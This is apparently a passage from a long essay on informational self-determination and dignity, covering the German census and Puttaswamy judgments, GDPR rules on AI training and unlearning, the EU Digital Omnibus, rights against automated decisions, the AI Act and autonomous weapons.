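The judges could build on a 1969 decision, in which the court had written that the state may not register and catalogue a person's whole personality, even in an anonymous survey, because that would treat him as a thing to take stock of. In 1983 the judges added that a computer, unlike a clerk limited to his paper files, could combine records from many offices into a nearly complete picture of someone, who could neither check it nor control who used it. The court concluded that no piece of data is trivial once computers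 process it, because its importance depends on what else it can be combined with. By that reasoning, even a post about gardening can be harmful, because together with a few others it may show where the man lives and when he is away.

The court also considered how people behave when they don't know what the authorities know about them. Someone who expects an official to record that she went to a demonstration may stay home. The judges thought this would harm democracy as well as her, since a free society depends on citizens who are willing to take part in it. They therefore defended autonomy both as an end in itself and as useful to democracy.

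The judges derived a right to informational self-determination from the constitution's guarantees of dignity and free development of the personality. This right lets people decide, in principle, when and how data about them are disclosed and used. But the judges said no one has absolute control over "their" data, because information about a person also depicts social life and so isn't that person's alone. The state may limit the right if it has an overriding public interest and a clear statute, and it must normally use the data only for the purpose the statute names.

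Statistics were a partial exception, since nobody can list in advance everything a census will be useful for. The court allowed the state to collect answers for many purposes, but required it to anonymize them early and keep them from officials who make decisions about individuals. It upheld most of the census questions but struck down the comparison with the registers of residents. West Germany finally held its census in 1987.

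### The Puttaswamy judgment

In 2012 K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired Indian judge, challenged Aadhaar, a system that gives residents of India a number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. The government answered that the Indian constitution contains no right to privacy, and two old Supreme Court judgments supported its position. On 24 August 2017 nine judges of the court unanimously ruled that the right exists.

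India's constitution doesn't mention privacy, but the Supreme Court found a right to it in the guarantee of life and personal liberty, which the court had long read as a guarantee of life with dignity. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, who wrote for four of the nine judges, called privacy "the constitutional core of human dignity". He reasoned that people can't live by their own choices about family, faith and their bodies if others can always watch and interfere. He extended this reasoning to personal information, because a company or a ministry can learn about those choices from the records people leave behind.

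The government had also argued that privacy mattered mainly to the well-off, while the poor needed the benefits that Aadhaar would deliver. Chandrachud replied that rulers had often used this argument to excuse terrible abuses, and that the poor also need rights if they are to hold a government to account.

As in Germany, the right has limits. The state may interfere with privacy if a law allows it, the aim is legitimate and the interference is proportionate. Chandrachud's examples of legitimate aims include encouraging innovation and stopping the waste of welfare money. In 2018 five judges applied the test to Aadhaar. Four of them upheld its use for welfare benefits, partly because food and income also serve the dignity of the poor. But the court struck down a provision that let private companies use Aadhaar to identify people.

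Both courts derived a right over data from dignity, but both allowed the state's interests to outweigh it. The right is therefore weaker than the ban on shooting down a passenger plane. Whoever wants the data must justify taking them, which is a stricter requirement than the welfare view imposes but a looser one than an absolute constraint. Both cases concerned the state, so people who want protection from companies depend mostly on legislation.

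### Consent, purpose and the right to say no

Consent is the most direct of several tools for informational self-determination in the EU's GDPR. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. This is close to what Kleingeld means by genuine consent, although many clicks on consent banners don't meet this standard.

Purpose limitation requires organizations to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. This protects people who have agreed to share their data. For example, a patient who gives a blood sample to a diabetes clinic has agreed to a diagnosis, and the clinic can't treat her agreement as permission to sell her results to an employer.

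General-purpose AI fits this rule badly, because the company doesn't know whether people will use its model to write poems or assess job applicants. The German court let statisticians collect data for open-ended purposes, but only under strict conditions. The company might argue that training resembles statistics, since a model learns general patterns. To get the same treatment, it would have to remove names early and make sure nobody could use the model to find out about the people in its training data.

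The right to object lets people stop a use of their data that began without their consent, and the right to erasure lets them have the data deleted in certain circumstances, such as when an objection succeeds, but neither right requires the company to ask before using the data.

### Legitimate interest

Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR, and an organization needs only one. Legitimate interest is the hardest to reconcile with self-determination. A company may rely on this ground if it has a lawful interest, if it needs the data to pursue that interest, and if the person's interests or fundamental rights don't outweigh it. The company weighs these interests itself, and often nobody checks its decision unless someone complains.

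This is a trade-off within a law about rights. On the free-choice view, it seems wrong for one party to decide for the other. Defenders of dignity can point out that the German court required a statute and an overriding public interest, whereas a private interest may be enough here.

Still, a law that always required consent would be unworkable. A bank couldn't investigate fraud if the fraudster had to agree, and a historian couldn't name a living politician who refused. Some of these uses also protect other people's dignity. Using data without consent is easiest to defend when the person could have expected the use and there seems to be no practical way to ask.

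AI companies already rely on legitimate interest to train on personal data. According to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), current law allows this in principle, depending on the data, the purpose and the risks in each case. In May 2025 a German consumer organization asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The court refused after a summary hearing. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no milder way to pursue it that would be equally effective. The court also gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object.

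Under the GDPR, the company that copied the man's gardening advice probably doesn't need his permission. Normally it would have to tell him it had copied the advice, but the law makes an exception where contacting people would take disproportionate effort, so a notice on a website he never visits may be enough. If he finds out, he can object "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation", and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. When people object to direct marketing, they don't have to give a reason and the company must always stop.

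The thread about his father's illness is a harder case for the company. The GDPR generally forbids using health data without explicit consent or another listed exception. One exception covers data that people have clearly made public about themselves, but it doesn't cover the father's data, because his son published the thread. Informational self-determination belongs to each person separately, so the father has his own claim, although he may not know the thread exists.

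### Removing a person from a trained model

If the man objects before training, the company can leave his posts out. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" after training, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from the model.

During training, each piece of text slightly changes a very large set of numbers, and each later change builds on the earlier ones. Once the model has processed trillions of words, no particular number comes from the man's posts alone. The only way to be certain that their influence is gone is to retrain the model without them, which can cost many millions of euros for a large model.

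Engineers have tried to reduce the retraining needed when somebody withdraws their data. One method splits the training data among, say, twenty smaller models and combines their answers, so that the company has to retrain only the model that used the withdrawn data. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which makes the combined system less capable, so the method works poorly for large language models.

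Another approach is to train the finished model a little further to make it worse at reproducing the unwanted material. This is much cheaper, but it may only hide what the model learned. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models treated with versions of this approach that also aimed to preserve their other abilities kept, on average, 21% of what they were supposed to forget. When the researchers then stored the models' numbers less precisely, as companies often do to save memory, the share rose to 83%. The changes that produced the forgetting were so small that rounding removed most of them.

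Lawyers disagree about whether the right to erasure applies to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so a person can demand changes to what it produces but not to the model. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, did not accept that as a general rule. In its opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to get personal data out of it.

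Regulators can also order a company to delete a whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission did so in 2021, after Everalbum used customers' pictures from its photo app to develop face recognition. Such orders discourage companies from ignoring consent. But if a hundred million people use a model, deleting it because it was trained on one man's gardening tips would be hard to justify on the welfare view, and even a defender of dignity might prefer that the company leave his tips out of the next version.

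Many companies can instead filter what a model produces. A filter may keep the father's illness private, which is most of what the family needs. The gardening advice was never secret, and if the man objects that the company used it without asking, filtering the output doesn't address his objection.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission expected the package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The EU adopted the part that amends the AI Act in July 2026. The part on data, which would also affect the rules for automated decisions, is still under negotiation.

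A proposed Article 88c of the GDPR would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the conditions, which include a balancing test, using no more data than necessary, and an "unconditional right to object". Anyone could have their data left out without giving a reason, as with direct marketing. In return, companies could be more certain that they don't need consent. Another change would allow some sensitive data to stay in training sets where removing it isn't feasible.

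The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and sent the records to an AI company that couldn't identify anyone, the records would no longer count as personal data when the company held them, and the patients would lose their GDPR rights against the company.

In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion. They accepted legitimate interest as a basis for AI, with safeguards, but opposed the new definition. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The authorities' priorities make sense if the aim is to protect self-determination, because people who lose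 a balancing test still have rights they can exercise, whereas people whose data no longer count as personal do not.

The Council, which represents the EU's national governments, changed its position on Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described an April draft that left the article out. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized a similar draft in June for moving much of the reform into explanatory passages and guidance, which lack the binding force of law. Governments led by Germany and Poland then blocked that draft. *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, reports that some governments wanted more room for AI training.

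On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed on a position that brought the provision back as Article 88bis. As *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it, the position lets companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test remains, because it is part of that ground, and the right to object applies whatever ground a company relies on. Sensitive data may be in the training set only incidentally. A company that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. So the Council would accept a filter for the father's illness if deletion weren't possible.

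The Council kept the existing definition of personal data. But under a new article, coded records wouldn't count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the patients, which would give the AI company in the hospital example much of what the Commission had offered.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany's government thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly, and it had earlier asked for looser rules on AI than the Council adopted, so its vote doesn't show that it wanted stricter limits on AI.

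### "Digital expropriation"

Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded the campaign group noyb and has won several major cases about data transfers, calls the Council's text "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). He complains that governments have agreed to give AI companies people's data for free. The group says companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they use data for AI, including old messages and data about people who were never their customers.

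Cornelißen's account of the balancing test is more convincing as a reading of the law. An article that refers to legitimate interest brings in that ground's conditions unless it clearly replaces them. But noyb has a point about practice. The company weighs the interests first, and once a statute names AI training as a legitimate interest, an official has less reason to find that it weighed them wrongly. EDRi makes this more careful version of the argument when it warns that a case-by-case test could turn into "a broad permission structure".

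The group also complains, more narrowly, that the Council has only referred to the existing right to object, which would apply anyway. This matters more to the writer because, if the group is right, the Council has dropped the part of the Commission's proposal that helped him most. He would again have to explain why his particular situation entitles him to refuse, and "I don't want to help" might not be enough.

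"Expropriation" is an odd word for a defender of dignity to choose, because only property can be expropriated, and the German court denied that people own data about themselves. Constitutions also usually let the state expropriate land for a public purpose if it pays. Payment would largely answer a complaint about taking data for free, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the company had to ask. The education unions' slogan in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) is closer to Kant, because its complaint is about what people are being used for, not the price.

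Critics have a good argument on the welfare view as well. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that the Commission's new grounds for AI training mainly help large foreign companies, which already hold huge amounts of data and can afford lawyers to deal with the uncertainty. He adds that the Commission expects all its simplification packages together to save less than €12 billion a year, or about 0.07% of the EU's economic output. That figure excludes any value from better AI, which supporters consider the reform's main benefit.

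Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR has so far applied the same rules to every technology, while Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real people's data. The three countries' objection is reasonable, since nothing in the census judgment's reasoning suggests that a person's claim should weaken because the software is AI.

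Parliament hasn't agreed on a position. Two of its committees published a draft report on 25 June 2026 that kept most of the GDPR's safeguards for individuals, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But EDRi notes that the draft left out issues on which the political groups disagreed, and other members have since proposed more than 1,500 amendments. One of the two lead negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, rejects any compromise on data protection. The other, the conservative Aura Salla, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. They hope for a position in February 2027, though an adviser in Parliament quoted in Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026) expects it to take longer. Negotiations with the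 Council can't begin until Parliament has a position, so the present GDPR still applies.

### Public posts in India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives the man who wrote the posts almost no case, although Modi told the summit in New Delhi that data belongs to those who generate it. The Act doesn't apply to personal data that a person has made public. Its example is a woman who blogs her views and makes her personal data available on social media. The Act doesn't require a company to get her consent before copying her posts to train a model, and she can't use it to have them erased. Copyright may still protect her writing.

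The exemption treats publication as consent to all purposes, which is exactly the inference that purpose limitation was meant to prevent. It does have some merit, because people who publish their views want others to read them, and a law that made every reader justify taking notes would be absurd.

In other respects the Act is stricter than the GDPR. It has no general legitimate-interest ground, so a company needs consent for any use that isn't on a specific list. The exemption covers only data that people publish about themselves, so it doesn't cover the father's illness. An AI company would seem to need the father's consent to use the sentence about his illness, but no one's consent to use the rest of the thread.

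The Act also does little for a citizen who wants a ministry to delete her records. It gives people a right to erasure that doesn't apply to the state, and it lets the central government exempt whole agencies for reasons such as national security. Modi's later phrase about national rights over data describes this law better than his line in the speech.

### Control, payment or collective governance

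Three remedies are available to people who think that the present rules give the writer too little.

| Remedy | Who would favour it | Whom it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Individual control | The free-choice view, and Kantian versions of the dignity view | Relatives and others who appear in his data, and anyone who never hears about the use |
| Payment | The free-choice view if he can refuse the offer; the welfare view if money keeps people writing | People who object to the use at any price |
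| Collective governance | Relational versions of the dignity view; the welfare view if the group bargains well | Members who disagree with the group |

Individual control could mean asking people before using their data or letting them refuse later. Only the first option satisfies Kleingeld's test. A right to refuse later is much easier to provide, and an unconditional one would give the writer most of what he wants if he heard about it in time. Neither option helps his sisters, because he would still decide what happens to the family's medical history.

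People who agree on little else support paying for data. Salla wants Europe to raise data in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies at least have to pay for what they use. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's government proposed that AI developers be allowed to train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, as long as they pay royalties into a common fund. Authors would receive an income but could not refuse the use of their work, so a defender of free choice should dislike the proposal almost as much as copying without payment.

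Deciding what to pay for is also hard, because payment by volume rewards people for their contribution without compensating them for what they lose. If the company divided a fund of €100 million a year by the amount of text each person wrote, a man who wrote a millionth of the text would receive €100. Nearly all of it would be for his gardening advice and restaurant reviews. The sentence that names his father's illness would earn a fraction of a cent, although the family might have paid a great deal to keep it private.

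Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows how collective governance can work. Volunteers recorded about 300 hours of Māori speech, which the broadcaster used to build its own speech recognition. It declined to give the recordings to outside technology companies, and it licenses its data on the condition that its use benefits Māori people. No single speaker could have obtained such terms, because one person's voice is of little use to a company. The EU has had rules since 2022 for intermediaries and cooperatives that manage data for their members, and the draft report in Parliament would add to those rules.

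But the speakers of a language have a shared interest in its survival. The millions of people whose posts train a large model share little else, so it isn't clear who could speak for them. A gardener and a novelist, for example, would want different terms. A vote also can't protect a dissenter like the woman in the village who has HIV.

The remedies can be combined. For ordinary public text, where the main complaint is about work and fairness, a collective body could negotiate payment while individuals keep an unconditional right to be left out of the next model. For health and other sensitive data, the law could require companies to ask permission first from the person the data describe, rather than the person who posted them. A strict Kantian would still object that the company used the gardening advice without asking, but the writer could opt out, a right that neither the GDPR nor the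 Indian Act now guarantees him.

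## What follows for automated decisions

The woman whose loan the bank refused objects that software rejected her application without any employee looking at it. A right to opt out of AI training would not help her, because she wanted the bank to use her records and it could hardly have lent to her without them. Many governments now say that people in her position should be able to get a decision from a person.

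*The right to human decision* reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed a right to a human decision. A law can provide this right by letting people appeal a machine's decision to a human, letting them choose a human decision-maker from the start, or keeping machines out of some decisions altogether. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues defend the right on grounds of dignity. They want humans to make the final decision, or at least be able to review it, in matters such as credit, healthcare, jobs and criminal justice.

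Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that none of the main reasons given for such a right justifies it in general. He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, for example, one in ten of the people it gives a 10% risk of default do default. Huq means something broader, that the software should learn from sound data, meet industry performance standards, and comply with rules on fair procedure, privacy and equality. If it wrongly refuses people, its owner should improve it for everybody rather than have an employee review the cases of those who complain. Huq writes about governments, but most of his argument also applies to banks.

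He also makes the right to a human decision more precise. People choose the software's data, its goal and its cut-off, so every automated decision already involves some human judgement. The right adds something only if a person exercises judgement after the software has classified a particular applicant.

### Being judged as an individual

The bank's software compared the applicant with earlier borrowers with similar records, and refused her because too many of them had failed to repay. She might object that the bank judged her by what other people did. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) points out that if this is wrong, the objection applies to algorithmic decisions in general, because they treat people as members of groups by design.

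But people generalize too. The paper discusses a reply by the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Suppose an employer stops judging job applicants by whether they smoke and tests each of them instead. The employer still relies on a generalization about how people with a given score go on to perform, even though the test looks more individual. A loan officer who trusts anyone with a steady job also generalizes. Huq adds that software can consider more facts about a person than an officer can.

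The applicant has a better argument if she complains about the facts the software left out. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) observes that in a fully automated decision, usually nobody considers any further information about the person. She missed three payments while she was in hospital, but her hospital stay can't affect the result if the software has no input for it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) connects this complaint with dignity, which it says requires respect for each person's uniqueness, though not a decision in her favour.

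Huq answers that many rules make new facts irrelevant. A driver who breaks a 50 mph limit can't excuse this by explaining that the road was empty, as he might if the law only required him to drive reasonably. That is a good reply for a benefit with a fixed income limit, but not for the bank, which wants to know how likely the borrower is to repay. A hospital stay that is now over affects that likelihood.

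He would then tell the bank to add illness to the software's data. For something as common as illness, this may be better than a hearing, since it also helps applicants who would never have complained. It would help less with a man who missed his payments because his brother had stolen his bank card. The bank will never have enough cases like his to learn from, but an employee could see without any that the theft doesn't make him a careless borrower.

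Huq wrote before chatbots were in general use, and a language model could now read the man's explanation and take the theft into account. If it did so reliably, he would have been judged as an individual without a human taking part, and anyone who still thought he was owed a human decision would need another reason.

### Being heard

Huq takes his best example of a useful hearing from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, failed an automated background check and was denied federal housing assistance. The check was wrong, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

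Huq considers her story misleading because it leaves out the other people who would ask for a hearing. Those with money and education are more likely to appeal, whether or not the software got their case wrong, and a reviewer can't easily tell true explanations from false ones. Some appeals will therefore overturn correct decisions. In the invented example of the 10,000 loan applications, hearings produced a net gain of €40,000, assuming they led to no additional bad loans. If each bad loan costs the bank €5,000, eight additional bad loans would cancel the gain.

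Huq also denies that a mistake about Taylor was enough to wrong her. This part of his argument is weak, because even if a system is acceptable as a whole, we can still owe something to the people it misjudges. Courts convict people on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means accepting that they will sometimes convict the innocent. Yet few of us think a prisoner who can now prove her innocence should stay in prison.

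His doubts about whether being heard matters for its own sake are more serious. To get a human decision, a welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who assesses her in a few minutes and may dislike her. Software can spare her that, and the tenant who wanted software to assess him because letting agents reacted to his accent would agree. This is a good reason to let people choose, but it isn't a reason to refuse a hearing to those who ask for one.

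Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener may be little more than "an aesthetic preference", which our children might not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also suggests that the public may come to prefer decisions made by AI. But an insult can depend on custom and still be an insult. Refusing to shake someone's hand, for example, is rude only where people shake hands. If most people today take being refused without a hearing as a sign of contempt, a bank that knows this has a reason to give people a hearing. That reason would disappear if customs changed, which is a problem for the dignity view because a constraint is not supposed to depend so much on custom.

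*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) offers a firmer basis. It draws on the philosopher Moshe Halbertal, who counts making people helpless as a way of humiliating them, and argues that opaque and biased algorithmic decisions do this. Someone who can't find out why she was refused or do anything about it is helpless whatever the local customs are. But she would be much less helpless if software gave her a clear reason and corrected the mistakes she pointed out. The argument therefore supports a right to an explanation and an effective appeal more clearly than a right to have a human involved.

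### Having someone answer for the result

Someone unfairly refused a loan can ask the loan officer why, and the officer may have to defend himself to his manager, whereas software faces no consequences for its decisions. Huq replies that the software's designers gave their reasons in advance, when they chose its data and its goal, and that code may bind them to those reasons more firmly than judges' reasons bind them. This protects applicants against favouritism, but the designers never considered this particular applicant, and she cannot question them.

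Still, somebody can answer for a result without having decided it. A car maker is liable for faulty brakes even if none of its managers inspected that car. The applicant needs a person or organization that must justify the refusal if she challenges it and correct it if it can't be justified. The bank could accept that duty and still let software make the initial decision.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticize the inference that because humans decide badly, machines would do better. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, since he would keep machines away from decisions that have an ethical element or offer nothing suitable to predict, such as judging a teacher's contribution to her pupils. Part of the disagreement is about which decisions are only predictions. A bank can predict whether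 an applicant will repay, but its managers also have to decide how much risk to accept to help people who have been ill. They make that decision, perhaps without noticing, when they set the cut-off.

### From France's 1978 law to the GDPR

France's data protection law of January 1978 limited automated decisions. When judges assessed someone's conduct, they could not base their decision on automatic processing of data describing the person's profile or personality. Public offices and private companies could not base such a decision on that processing alone. The law also gave people the right to know and dispute the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

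The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required every member state to adopt a similar rule. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated traits such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission was worried partly about who would answer for such decisions. When it explained an earlier draft, it warned that a decision-maker might give too much weight to a machine's apparently objective result and abdicate responsibility.

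Hardly anyone used these rules. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) calls Article 15 of the directive a "dead letter", and Huq found only one German judgment that seemed to concern it, which held that the rule did not cover credit scoring. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR kept much of the old wording, but it binds companies directly and regulators can enforce it with large fines.

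### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain automated decisions. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) divides the rule into four conditions, and the applicant's case meets all four.

| Condition | The refused applicant |
|---|---|
| There is a decision | The bank refused her a loan |
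| It rests solely on the processing | No employee looked at her application |
| The processing is automated | Software calculated her score and compared it with the cut-off |
| It has legal or similarly significant effects | The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example |

The bank may still let software decide if the decision is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract with her, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if she has given explicit consent.

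The bank would probably rely on the contract. Data protection authorities interpret "necessary" strictly, so the bank would have to show that no less intrusive method would reasonably work. A bank that receives thousands of applications a day through an app has a better case than one that receives ten a week. Consent is harder to rely on because it must be freely given, and the applicant's would not be if her only alternative was to go without a loan. It would help the bank if she could have asked for a loan officer to decide instead.

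If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, she has a right to human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. *The European Union general data protection regulation* suggests that a telephone line where customers can ask a person to reconsider might be enough. She could then explain the three missed payments. The employee would need the power to change the decision but would not have to approve the loan.

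Article 22 also makes Huq's remedy harder to apply. It generally forbids fully automated decisions based on health data unless the person has given explicit consent or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The bank therefore couldn't simply add hospital stays to the software's data, even to help people who had been ill.

The weakest point in the rule is the word "solely". AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits. A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it, and the state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. An EU office that did this could argue that Article 22 did not apply because a person had made every decision. EU guidance says the human's involvement must be meaningful, but the GDPR doesn't define a meaningful review.

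### What the EU Court of Justice added

The Court of Justice has closed a loophole in Article 22. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a woman a low score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline and said the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she could be left without an explanation, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so companies must comply with it even if nobody complains.

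If the applicant's bank had bought her score from an agency, she could now bring a claim against the agency as well. But whether the ruling applies depends on how much weight the bank gives the score. If its officers really consider it alongside other evidence and often depart from it, neither the score nor the refusal necessarily falls under Article 22.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after a credit agency's automated check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and lawyers had argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) says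 the ruling settled much of the debate.

The agency couldn't meet this duty by handing over a complicated formula. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person affected may see.

So the bank might have to tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of three. She would then know what to explain and whom to ask. This would remove much of the helplessness that Aizenberg and van den Hoven describe, although software could write the explanation.

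A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit, whose rules are due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a further protection. They can ask for human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing. Because the assessment doesn't have to be "solely" automated, a bank still has this duty if an employee glances at each score.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 5 of the AI Act is closer to an absolute constraint. Since February 2025 it has banned certain uses of AI, with no exception simply for doing more good than harm. One ban covers scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation* notes that the Commission's original proposal justified bans partly on grounds of human dignity. In June 2026 Parliament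 approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

Article 5 also forbids using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality traits. According to the Act's preamble, people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". This is the strictest form of the argument for individual judgement, and legislators applied it to suspicion of crime but not to credit. The police may not treat a man as a likely thief because he is in debt, but a bank may refuse him a loan for that reason. The distinction is defensible because suspecting someone of a crime is a kind of blame, which should depend on what the person has done, whereas a bank only needs to estimate a risk.

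The Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires the software's maker to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. This differs from a right to a human decision, because a bank could comply by giving trained employees the power to override the software, even if none of them ever opened a particular applicant's file. Article 14 is closer to Huq's proposal in that it aims to improve the whole system.

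Under Article 86, the applicant herself can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role and the main elements of the decision, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports. The article covers decisions based on the software's output, including those that a person made with its help, so it applies to cases that Article 22 leaves out. But it doesn't entitle her to reply to the explanation.

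She may have to wait for these protections. The compromise text of the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave its final approval in June. Article 14 is among the delayed rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so a bank could argue that it has no practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

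### Moves towards more automation

In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed turning Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which companies may make them. The exceptions would have stayed much the same, but a company could have called an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it just as well. The small bank with ten applications a week could then have stopped using its loan officers. Customers would have kept their rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

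On the welfare view, this looks harmless as long as people can still get mistakes corrected. For a defender of dignity, it reverses the burden of proof. At present a bank has to justify deciding without a human, whereas under the proposal a customer would have had to ask for one.

National governments resisted the change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council text from early in the year that appeared to drop the new structure. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that by May a revised draft restated, in an explanatory passage, the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. White's summary of the main points of the position agreed in October mentions no change to Article 22. The current article still applies for now.

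The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already gone further by replacing Article 22 through its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *Unequal Uncertainty* explains that fully automated decisions are now allowed by default unless they rely on sensitive data, such as health records. This permission covers most credit scoring and predictions of reoffending. People must still receive information about such a decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

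A British applicant who is refused therefore has nearly the same remedies as an applicant in the EU whose bank relies on the contract exception. The change matters more where no exception would have applied, for example when a company screens people with whom it has no contract. The Act also lets a government minister define what counts as meaningful human involvement. Critics quoted in the paper fear that companies will add a token human to avoid the safeguards, which would leave people worse off than if software had openly made the decision.

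A few governments protect people even less. India's data protection law gives people no right to challenge an automated decision, although the same government promised that they would never become mere data points.

### Machines that decide to kill

Where Article 22 lets software decide, people can be heard and contest the result only afterwards. A borrower who is refused a loan can complain and may get it a month later, but a person killed by an automated decision can't contest it. If people are ever owed a human decision whatever the consequences, the decision to kill them should be the clearest case.

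Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer and the UN Human Rights Council's expert on unlawful killings, argued to the Council in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they "lack morality and mortality". He was writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has switched them on. He asked governments to suspend work on these weapons until they had agreed on international rules. Heyns thought a human being had to make the decision to kill and take responsibility for each life lost.

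In later work he based the objection on dignity. A weapon that selects its own targets reduces people to objects, "zeros and ones" in its sights, and they have nobody whose humanity they could appeal to. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described an enemy soldier running along a trench half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't shoot, because he now saw the man as a fellow creature rather than a fascist. The soldier had no right to this mercy, as Huq would point out, but he would have had no chance of it from an autonomous weapon.

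Heyns accepted that machines might behave better than soldiers in some ways, since they don't kill out of panic or revenge. If autonomous weapons killed five civilians in an attack where soldiers would have killed ten, that would be a powerful reason to use them on the welfare view, at least if they didn't also make wars more frequent. Heyns's argument would still rule them out, and its defenders would have to justify the five additional deaths to the victims' families.

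Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist who also opposes autonomous weapons, doubts that campaigners should rest their case on dignity. In a 2019 article she pointed out that the word has many meanings and that other ways of killing people also fail to respect their dignity. People bombed from 10,000 metres can't appeal to the pilot's humanity either. Sharkey thought campaigners had stronger objections, such as machines' difficulty in telling soldiers from civilians, the need for meaningful human control, and the danger that such weapons would make it easier to start a war. She acknowledged, though, that dignity has an immediate appeal for many people.

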